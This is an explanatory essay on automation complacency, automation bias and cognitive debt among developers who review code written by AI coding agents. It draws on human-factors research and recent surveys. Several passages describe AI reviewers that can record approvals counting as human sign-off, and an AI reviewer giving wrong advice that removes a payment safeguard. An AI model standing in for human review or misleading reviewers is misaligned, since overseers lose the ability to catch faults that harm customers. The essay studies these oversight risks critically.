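# Automation complacency and loss of ownership in reviewing AI-written code and analysis

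## What it means to review and own work that an AI wrote

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files and runs tests by itself after someone gives it a goal. Programmers who use one write less code and read more of it. The agent produces a change, and a person decides whether it goes into the product. Similarly, in data analysis, a person signs off on figures that a model computed. Whoever signs off still has to answer for the result. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried about having to answer for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. The respondents were volunteers, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists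 than of how common it is.

### From a task to merged code

In an invented example, a company that runs an invoicing service wants its staff to be able to refund part of an invoice, so a developer gives the task to an agent. The agent reads the repository (the project's shared code and its history) and makes a plan. It then edits a branch, a separate copy of the code that customers don't use, and saves its edits in batches called commits. GitHub, a code-hosting platform, describes this sequence for its own agent in *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. All of this can happen before anyone opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. The refund pull request changes 600 lines in 14 files.

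Automated tests run next. Each test calls the code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. On GitHub, by default, a person looks over an agent's changes before letting automated jobs like these run, because the jobs may have access to passwords and keys. A project can turn this step off. In the refund case, every test passes. A reviewer reads the diff, which shows the removed and added lines, and approves it. Someone merges the pull request, and the change reaches customers in the next release.

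The code files each refund under the invoice number and the date, so a second refund for the same invoice on the same day overwrites the first. A customer with an invoice of 100 who gets refunds of 30 and 20 in one afternoon should see a balance of 50, but the service shows 80 because it keeps only the refund of 20. No test covers two refunds on one day, so no test fails. A fault like this, which the available tests and checks do not reveal, is a silent defect.

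A reviewer's approval stays in the project's records, but Farrag and Saber (2026) point out that it shows that a party with the authority to approve did so, but not what that party understood. Their paper, *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding agents with eighteen policy documents from seven providers. The providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the AI's work. GitHub's terms for individuals cover reviewing, testing and validating AI output before using it, and the terms of Cursor, another coding tool, cover evaluating any suggestion. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation they collected that would record whether the user had done these checks.

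The approver need not be a person, either. Cursor documents a product that evaluates pull requests against criteria the customer sets once, then records an approval that looks the same as a human one. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a similar option, off by default, that lets its AI reviewer submit an approval that counts toward the number a project requires. In 2025, by contrast, GitHub barred the person who had assigned a task to its agent from approving the resulting pull request in projects that required approvals, so someone else had to review it.

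### What code review is for

Reviewing work most obviously means finding its faults, and programmers say so too. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people who reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those dealt with simple slips of logic such as a forgotten corner case. Comments on tidiness and readability were twice as common as comments on defects. The interviews suggest that a lack of defects in the code doesn't fully explain the low share of defect comments. Reviewers complained that colleagues focused on formatting because it was easy, and some admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code they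 did not know.

Review also spreads knowledge. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought this up unprompted. One manager wanted reviews to train "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. Authors learn from the comments, and reviewers learn that the change exists and roughly how it works. When an agent writes the change, there is no human author to learn from the comments, so the reviewer may be the only person who learns anything, or nobody may learn at all.

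A reviewer who approves a change also shares responsibility for it with the author. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey on the future of code review, describes review as a way to distribute responsibility within a team and notes that tools can take over part of the evaluation but cannot bear any of the responsibility. Its respondents expected more automation but still insisted on human oversight, some citing legal exposure.

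*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues against keeping human review, on the grounds that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply and at higher volume. Agents can look for defects, enforce style, and write explanations and summaries on demand, which the paper considers a more reliable way to spread knowledge than a busy colleague's remarks. It predicts that as agents write faster, the queue for human review will grow until people under time pressure approve code as a formality. This prediction is plausible, since 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. The claim about knowledge is weaker, because an explanation doesn't spread knowledge until somebody on the team has read and absorbed it. The paper also takes four goals of review from Bacchelli and Bird (defects, style, knowledge transfer, team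 awareness) but omits shared ownership of the code, which they also recorded as a motive and which is the hardest to hand to a machine.

### Complacency, bias and the errors that follow

Automation complacency, a term from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, usually after it has been reliable for a while. A reviewer is complacent if they read the agent's first thirty pull requests line by line, found nothing wrong, and now scroll through the refund change in two minutes. *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warned early that a few good experiences with an assistant tempt people to be less vigilant. Skimming a throwaway prototype is a sensible way to save time rather than complacency, because little depends on the code and the risk is low.

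Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. Suppose a customer reports a balance of 80 where they expected 50, and a developer closes the complaint because the agent's summary describes the refund feature as complete and the tests pass. The developer looked at the contrary evidence but discounted it. This differs from complacency, which is checking too little in the first place, though one person can easily show both.

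The resulting mistakes are called omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an AI reviewer comments on three of the fourteen files, and the human opens only those three and misses the overwriting in a fourth. A commission error is acting on incorrect output from the system. If the AI reviewer wrongly labels a check against duplicate payments as redundant and the developer deletes it, some customers will pay twice.

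### Cognitive debt

None of those terms covers a developer who pays attention but still does not know how the program works. In early 2026, programmers took up the term "cognitive debt" for this. In a blog post that February, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, compared it with technical debt, the established term for shortcuts in code that make later changes slower and more expensive. Cognitive debt is in the developers' minds and builds up when they no longer know what a program is supposed to do, how it does it, or how to change it. Storey did not claim to have coined the term, which she described as "gaining traction recently". Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, trace it to an earlier study of essay writing in which people who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions.

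Storey's main example was a team of students in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight they could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Her reading of the case draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that a program consists of both its source text and a theory in the minds of the people who build it, and that they need this theory to change the program. The case illustrates Naur's idea, but it cannot show that AI caused the trouble, because it covers one team and has no comparison group that worked without AI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who linked to the post, gave a closer example of the problem. He had been prompting AI to add whole features without reviewing their implementation.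 He reported that this worked surprisingly well, but that he kept getting lost in his own projects.

Definitions still vary. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, treats cognitive debt as a property of a team, and adds intent debt, the lack of written reasons for why a system is as it is. Oertel and colleagues study it in individuals. The most usable version comes from Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, who reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources by practitioners. They define it as the accumulated gap between the understanding that a person or team has of the software and the understanding they need for present or future work on it. (Some writers call the same gap comprehension debt.)

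Programmers have always relied on libraries they never read, and this was mostly fine because their work did not require them to know how the libraries worked inside. The second half of that definition accounts for this. The invoicing team goes into debt when somebody asks for refunds in a second currency and no one can say where the refund amounts are stored or why the code files them partly by date. Until then the gap is hard to notice because the code runs and the tests pass, which is how the practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' study describe the debt building up.

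Readers of Storey's post also objected that all this is a failure of ordinary engineering discipline, and that clear specifications, rigorous review and good documentation would prevent it. She agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes new structure so easy to produce that even disciplined teams will have to deliberately slow down for their understanding to keep up.

### Three senses of ownership

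When people say "my code", they may mean that they must answer for it when it fails (responsibility), that they can explain and change it (comprehension), or that they regard it as theirs (felt ownership). Someone who writes a program by hand and then maintains it usually has all three, so one word is enough to cover them. When an agent writes the program, a person may have some of these without the others, so the three need to be distinguished.

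Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, describes a hypothetical case in which a model inserts a division by zero into a university's software, a developer approves the diff without reading it closely, and a student cannot enrol as a result. The model produced the faulty expression, and reviewing it did not make the developer its producer. Who should have caught the fault and who must now get the student enrolled are further questions, which may have different answers. Camargo also cites the "moral crumple zone", a term for blaming the nearest human even though that person had little control, which is a real risk for reviewers. An organisation can quickly make a reviewer responsible for 600 lines of code by policy, even if the reviewer doesn't understand them.

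*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) reports an experiment in which each participant programmed with AI assistants at three levels of autonomy, from minimal help to generating the complete code. The more the AI contributed, the less participants felt the code was theirs. They also felt less responsible for it once the AI went beyond minimal help, though some sense of responsibility remained at every level. Yet their stated willingness to accept accountability for a system in real use did not change, although no one in the experiment had to answer for an actual failure.

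Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, surveyed 33 students in a Brazilian course on AI-assisted development after a week of building applications with coding agents. The median student claimed 50% of the ideas and 20% of the code. Five agreed that the code reflected their ideas but disagreed that it was theirs. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) similarly tied ownership to having the idea rather than carrying it out. Seventeen of the students felt responsible for defects, but six of them could not have modified the code without the agent.

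Pinto and colleagues also compared the two members of each pair. The member who had made more of the commits tended to feel more ownership of the code, but did not report knowing it significantly better. The comparison covered only 14 pairs, and the statistical result was borderline. Working developers may well differ, because the course had set an extreme target of 100,000 lines in a week. Still, the finding is a reason not to take a developer's attachment to a project as a sign that they understand it.

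Reviewers seem to want more than a named owner for AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about AI-authored pull requests, respondents asked for a named maintenance owner before review about equally often for human-written changes (13.8%) and AI-written ones (12.6%). They gave higher priority to an explicit statement, "I can explain and maintain this change," when the change was AI-written. Someone who signs that statement promises both to understand the change and to take responsibility for it, but may not be able to keep that promise.

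### Lapsed attention and missing understanding

The refund defect can get past a reviewer in two ways. In the first, the reviewer knows the invoicing code well and knows that customers often return goods in several batches on one day. This reviewer would object at once to the line that files refunds by date, but never opens the file because the agent has been right for months and the tests pass. In the second, the reviewer is new to the service and reads all 600 lines carefully, but sees no reason to object to that line because nothing on the screen shows that two refunds in a day are normal.

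The expert and the newcomer need different remedies. Reminders, slower approvals or a rule that the reviewer must open every file might help the expert, but the newcomer has already done everything these measures require. The newcomer would benefit from an afternoon spent learning how refunds work, which the expert already knows. Bacchelli and Bird's survey is consistent with this. In it, 82% of the programmers reported that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. This is opinion rather than a count of defects caught, but the respondents reviewed code every week.

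People don't necessarily check code more carefully when they understand it less. Oertel and colleagues studied screen recordings of 35 people who each solved one small programming task by hand and another with an AI chat. The participants understood the AI-assisted code less well but checked it in much the same way, with 27 running the supplied tests on the AI-assisted code and 25 on their own. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and left the rest for later. The recordings show whether someone ran a check, but they are weaker evidence of how hard that person thought about the result.

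These problems may make each other worse. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the influence could run in either direction.

They also differ in how easily the team can fix a bug after the merge. If the expert skimmed the refund change, they will know which file to open when the first complaint about a balance of 80 arrives, and they can probably fix it within the hour. If nobody on the team understands how the service stores refunds, they will have to investigate or, more likely, send the agent another request, which produces another diff that someone has to approve.

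## Why people check less when automation is usually right

Long before coding agents, other people were in a similar position to the expert who skims the refund change. In chemical plants and airliners, a machine did the routine work while operators and pilots watched it and stepped in if it failed. Most of what psychologists know about lapsed checking comes from this kind of supervision, and much of it comes from students at simulated flight controls, so applying it to a person reading a diff takes some care.

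### The job that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983) described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants. A designer who considers human operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over is hard because something has usually gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill than usual but no longer gets practice from routine work. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and decisions about it, which are more useful than the raw readings. An operator who has only been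 watching and has to act quickly must do so without most of these.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, which measure how long people can keep looking out for rare signals, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators don't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A review checklist could fail in the same way if reviewers tick the items without paying attention to what they are checking.

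Part of Bainbridge's argument applies even to an operator who never gets bored. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and with more information than a person can, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the task in the first place, the operator has no sound basis for judging the results either. Bainbridge suggested that where a person must check the details, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which the refund defect does not, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control.

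Bainbridge's paper gives good reasons to expect that people will monitor reliable machines badly, but she ran no experiment for it. Finding out how badly, and under what conditions, required measurement.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh presented what they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people working with automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures, but only when they had other tasks to do as well. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether the reliability was constant or variable.

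So the participants could recognise a failure when they were looking for one. The automation's steady behaviour seems to have given them little reason to look, and they had other tasks to do. A variable system gives its user much more frequent reminders that it can be wrong.

People monitored well when they had no other task, which is somewhat at odds with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The results may differ because the vigilance studies used displays on which almost nothing happened. The condition with competing tasks is the relevant one for code review, because a developer running a coding agent is usually also writing something else, answering messages or supervising a second agent.

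### When the aid is silent, and when it is wrong

Those results concern failures of an automated system that people were meant to monitor. An aid that gives advice can also recommend the wrong thing. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes experiments that measured omission and commission errors separately.

In one of them, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press buttons when their craft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and in six other cases its instruction contradicted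 the instruments.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%), even though both groups had the same gauges. (Elsewhere the report puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, which would mean they missed 35% rather than 41%, but the gap between the groups is very large either way.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six, although checking the instruments would have shown that the instruction was wrong.

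Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses across all 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid was silent or wrong. The aid is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally serious, but a net harm once a mistake on the twelve is roughly twice as serious as a mistake on the others. A team that uses a coding agent faces a similar trade-off, and the faults that nobody catches are probably the more serious ones, because they reach customers.

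The students followed the aid even though they thought it was less accurate than it was, which doesn't quite fit the explanation that they trusted it too much. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but the students put the figure at about 81% or 82%. Students who estimated that more of its instructions were wrong did tend to make fewer errors. However, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66, the strongest of these) and more omission errors (0.44). They gave these answers after the flights, so some of them may have been explaining errors they knew they had made.

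Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss two accounts of the bias. In the overtrust account, people rely on a system more than its quality justifies. In the cognitive heuristic account, they use its output as a shortcut instead of looking for other information. Skitka's students fit the shortcut account better, on average. A team can correct overtrust by publishing the agent's error rate, but this gives no new information to someone who already knows the rate and still takes the shortcut.

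### Attention as the common cause

Researchers had largely studied complacency and automation bias separately, complacency in people who monitor a process and bias in people who receive advice. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both by how people allocate attention. People have limited attention and several tasks that need it. When a system is reliable, they learn from experience that looking at the raw information rarely changes anything, so they look elsewhere. They then miss problems the system doesn't flag (omission errors) and follow its advice when it is wrong (commission errors). Sometimes they do look at the information but don't take it in. Skipping a check does no harm as long as the system is right, so nothing corrects the habit.

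This account predicts that people will check less when they have more competing work, and that the effect will shrink when they have none, as the 1993 experiment found. Research on driving fits less well. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road markedly more often with the automation on, but that the literature was inconsistent on this and on whether partial automation changes a driver's mental workload at all.

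Expertise probably doesn't protect people much. Experts are better at recognising faults, but that only helps if they look, and they learn to check less after a run of successes, just as novices do. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and bias affect both experts and beginners. This is a problem for software teams, which often assume that sending agent-written code to their most senior people is enough.

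Telling people to check should do little if they already know that they ought to. The review found that practice did not remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The results of Skitka's next experiment were mostly consistent with this, with one exception. It used the same simulated tasks with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was also told what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

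Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member had an effect. Students told that they must verify followed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions on average, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 followed by students told only that they could verify. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59. None of these measures changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six.

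An explanation helped with wrong instructions but not with missing ones, probably because a wrong instruction arrives at a definite moment, when a person who remembers the warning can check it. To catch a missing instruction, the person would have to check the instruments constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to save. If this is right, a developer who has learned about automation bias might be more likely to question an AI reviewer's comment on line 40, but would be no more likely to open the eleven files it did not comment on. The benefit was limited even for wrong instructions, since the best-trained students still followed more than two in five of them.

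### Out of the loop

People who have stopped following what a system does are also slow to recover when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions) did some of the work. When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening in the task. The loss of awareness depended considerably on how much control the person had kept.

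Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. People who have to choose a route must work out where they are and what lies ahead, which they can skip when they are given the route, even if they read the same information. On this view, people stay informed by having to use the information, and reading it on a screen isn't enough.

If that is right, it should matter which part of the work a machine takes over. A medical system, for example, might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump itself. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a debate about how far such experiments generalise, discuss a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. In normal operation, people and machine together did better as the degree of automation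 rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, they did worse the more automated it had been (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in the six studies where more automation meant moving from a machine that analyses information to one that also chooses what to do (0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown).

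In programming, a tool that finds the relevant files or explains a failing test is on the analysis side of that boundary. A coding agent is well past it, since it decides how to store refunds and then writes the code. The reviewer first sees that decision in a finished diff.

These correlations come from rankings of which condition did better in each experiment, so they show how consistent the trade-off was but give little idea of its size. Only nine of the 18 studies measured performance after a breakdown, and 14 used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data like these can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would prefer to study complex work directly and derive design principles from that. Their objection applies here too, since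 a large software project is surely closer to their idea of a complex system than a joystick and four gauges are.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes when discussing safety investigations. Nobody can look at everything all the time, so a sensible person looks at a gauge that is almost never wrong less often than at one that is frequently wrong, and will sooner or later miss something. A missed failure therefore doesn't by itself show that the person was checking too little.

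A rough calculation shows where the line might lie. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, *d* the chance that a careful reading finds it, *L* the cost of letting it through and *c* the cost of the reading. The careful reading is worth doing if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one change in 50 has a serious fault, that a careful reading takes an hour and finds half of such faults, and that a missed fault in an internal report costs 20 hours of repair. The reading then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2 hours on average, and costs one. Skimming is the right choice. If the change handles customers' money and a missed fault costs 400 hours of repairs, refunds and apologies, the same reading saves four hours, and the developer who skims is making a mistake. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores what a reviewer learns by reading.)

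The reviewer has to estimate *p*, and a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. An agent whose changes were faulty 9% of the time would still produce 30 faultless changes in a row about once in 17 attempts. So 30 good pull requests can't rule out that fault rate with much confidence, even if the reviewer would have found every fault. A reviewer who has begun to skim finds fewer faults, so the agent's record looks better even though its work hasn't changed. This lowers the reviewer's estimate of *p* and makes skimming seem even more reasonable, which can happen even to someone trying to be entirely rational.

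To call people complacent, researchers have to show that they checked less than they should have, given how bad it is to check too much or too little. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model defines how an ideal operator would divide their looks among the tasks and assigns a penalty to departures from this. The best strategy here was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high had higher penalties for their monitoring. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, but it depends on the penalties chosen for the model. In an office, people rarely agree on how bad it is to check too much or too little,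 or write it down.

Skitka's flight experiment is harder to judge by this standard. The aid clearly caused students to miss events they would otherwise have seen. Whether they were wrong to rely on it depends on how much the twelve special events mattered, and the experiment set no greater penalty for missing those than for missing others. The errors made when the aid gave wrong instructions are clearer evidence of bias, because the students knew the gauges were always accurate. Even then, checking a gauge took attention away from the joystick.

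The choice of label also affects how an organisation responds. Alberdi and co-workers (2009), drawing partly on a case study of a computer aid in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make omission errors with alerting systems, which mark the places a person should look at. Organisations that blame errors on over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes.

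When the AI reviewer comments on only three of the refund change's files, a careful developer might read those first, find real problems in them, and reach the others tired and with the meeting about to start. This can happen even if they don't trust the tool too much, because its comments change the order in which they read. Warning them not to overtrust the tool would not fix that. The team could instead hide the tool's comments until the developer has read the whole diff once, though that has drawbacks too.

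A reviewer who misses a defect has not necessarily been complacent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface concealed the evidence they needed. In a large organisation's code, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so that evidence is missing unless it has been recorded. For example, a reviewer may miss the refund defect because only another team's repository shows that customers often return goods twice in a day.

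### From gauges to diffs

Code review differs from these experiments in ways that ought to help the reviewer. A reviewer can read a diff twice, leave it until the morning, run the tests, or ask a colleague, whereas a gauge in Skitka's simulation returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone had noticed. Reviewers do get tired, but the half-hour limit on vigilance applies to them only by analogy, because people in the vigilance studies were waiting for a signal that might never come, while a person reading code has something to work on in every line.

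In another respect, the reviewer is worse off than the students, who could check any instruction against an instrument they knew to be accurate. A code reviewer has no such instrument. Tests can pass when the code is wrong, as they did with the refund defect, and if the agent also wrote the tests, they may be based on the same misunderstanding as the code. To check the code properly, the reviewer has to work out what the program should do and compare that with what it does. If people skip a check that takes a second, as in the flight experiments, it seems fairly safe to infer that they are unlikely to be more willing to do one that takes an hour.

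Interviews with people who use AI give some direct evidence that success reduces checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals, about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One described examining the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another asks an agent to implement something, checks a few functions and carries on without reading the code. A third doesn't look at much of what the agent does unless it isn't working.

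The interviews also support the rational-checking objection. Participants adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available, and some were aware of doing so. One said they would not use the AI's output directly for a high-priority task. Another attributed their own lapses to a lack of discipline rather than a lack of awareness. But one participant said that when very busy they might not even notice that they had stopped thinking, and several realised it only when something went visibly wrong, in one case a citation to an article that did not exist. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because they covered only 12 people, all recalling their own behaviour. They do suggest that the same person may skip some checks deliberately and others without noticing.

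Visible failure matters because an agent's mistakes often look like finished work. An inexperienced programmer's bad code used to come with warning signs, such as clumsy names or half-written functions, that helped reviewers decide where to slow down. Agent-written code tends to be tidy even where it is wrong. In the experiment that followed the interviews, participants often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident.

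The finding most likely to carry over is that people check a reliable system less when other work competes for their attention. This effect depends on limited attention and competing tasks rather than a moving display, and developers face those conditions at least as much as pilots do. The difference between wrong advice and silence probably carries over too, since a missing comment from an AI reviewer is as easy to overlook as a missing prompt. The failure of the "Verify" message is a good reason to doubt that a reminder above the approve button will do much, although results from students using joysticks don't measure how programmers behave.

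The error rates should not be generalized beyond the laboratory. The students who followed 65% of wrong instructions were taking part for course credit, using one simulator and an aid that was wrong in a particular way. A professional could do far better with an afternoon to spare and a reputation to protect, or worse with ten pull requests waiting.

The out-of-the-loop results apply least directly to coding agents. In the meta-analysis, a failure meant that the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, so they knew something was wrong. A coding agent that mishandles refunds keeps producing changes, so the reviewer may not know there is a problem. The closest equivalent is an outage that the agent can't fix, when a developer has to repair the code by hand. Even then, the developer may be opening the files for the first time, whereas Endsley and Kiris's participants had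 lost track of a situation they could otherwise have followed.

Bainbridge foresaw something similar in process plants. Most of the people who monitored the automatic systems of her day had run the same plants by hand, and she reported a concern that these systems depended on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Many of the people who now review agent-written code learned to program without an agent, and some wrote the first version of the service they are reviewing.

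## What a person fails to learn by not writing the code

A developer who writes an invoicing service learns things about it that its files don't show. They may try storing refunds by date, then drop the idea when they see that customers return goods in batches. When an agent writes the refund feature, the team gets similar files, but nobody on the team has worked through those choices. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 measured what people lose this way. Most found a loss, though its size depended greatly on what people did while the AI was writing.

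### What writing teaches

Peter Naur's 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* set out the idea Storey drew on, that a program is a theory in its builders' minds. Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people have a theory of what they do if they can do it and also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how its parts correspond to things in the world and why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can also see how the request resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

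One of Naur's cases was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A second group of programmers took it over to extend it. They had the full source text, thorough documentation and personal advice from the group that wrote it, but several of the changes they proposed made no use of what the compiler's structure already offered and would have damaged that structure. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without this advice, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

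Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the code keeps running, and that new people cannot rebuild the theory from documents alone. He argued from cases he knew rather than from an experiment. His claim about documents is probably too strong, since programmers do eventually learn to change strangers' code safely. But the compiler case should worry reviewers, because the second group had more information than a reviewer of agent-written code usually has.

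Memory research gives another reason to expect that writing code helps people learn. In 1978, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf had people study pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Sometimes people read both words, and sometimes they saw only "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to produce the synonym themselves. They ended up with the same pairs either way, but they remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read, which psychologists call the generation effect.

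If developers learn from writing code mainly because of the generation effect, typing it out should help even when there is nothing to decide. But if Naur is right that understanding comes from making the decisions, a developer who settles the design and has an agent write the code might keep most of the benefit.

People forget some of what they learn by writing code. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger and colleagues (2018) asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with code they had worked on, and compared the answers with the projects' histories. They found that the forgetting curve from memory research, in which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, partly applied. An experiment that tests people minutes after they finish writing therefore probably measures the author's advantage at its largest.

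### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well people understood AI-assisted code and their own code, though their screen recordings also showed people checking both in much the same way. Their 35 participants were students, academics and software developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with an AI chat, and read only the description of a third task. The experimenter then planted faults, such as a reversed condition or a number shifted by one, with four in each solution the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants then looked for the faults without any help, and they had not known beforehand that they would have to.

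| | Self-written code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

In a model that adjusts for differences between tasks and between participants, a fault took 28% longer to find in AI-assisted code than in self-written code, and 2.7 times as long in unseen code. So people who prompt an AI, judge its output and fit it into a program learn a good deal about the result. The gap between self-written and AI-assisted code is smaller and less certain than the gap between either and unseen code. If there were no real difference between the first two, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 1 in 23 experiments.

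Memory explains part of the advantage. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. Oertel and colleagues accept that their test may have measured recall as much as comprehension. If so, some of the advantage would fade as the author forgets the code. But five participants also thought their own mistakes had helped, because they already knew where the code was likely to go wrong. That knowledge might last longer than the memory of a particular line.

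People were partly aware of the difference. In interviews, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Yet when 33 of them rated how well they understood the two solutions they had just produced, 18 gave both the same score. An extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per fault, so the ratings had some value.

### What the saved time cost

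The same experiment gives a rough price for letting the AI write. Participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to write a solution by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the AI chat, which is a saving of 10 minutes 10 seconds. They then spent 30 seconds longer on the fault search, so they were still 9 minutes 40 seconds ahead. But they also missed more. Out of four faults, they missed 0.46 on average in their own code and 0.80 in the AI-assisted code, a difference of 0.34. The AI chat therefore comes out ahead if a missed fault costs less than

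9 min 40 s ÷ 0.34 ≈ 28 minutes.

A missed fault might well take up less time than that in a script that someone runs once, but it would almost certainly take up more in the refund feature, where a single customer with a wrong balance could use up half an hour of staff time.

These figures can't simply be multiplied by the number of methods in a real product, partly because the 28-minute break-even point depends on every method containing four faults. If only one method in ten contained a fault and nothing else changed, the break-even point would rise to about 19 hours.

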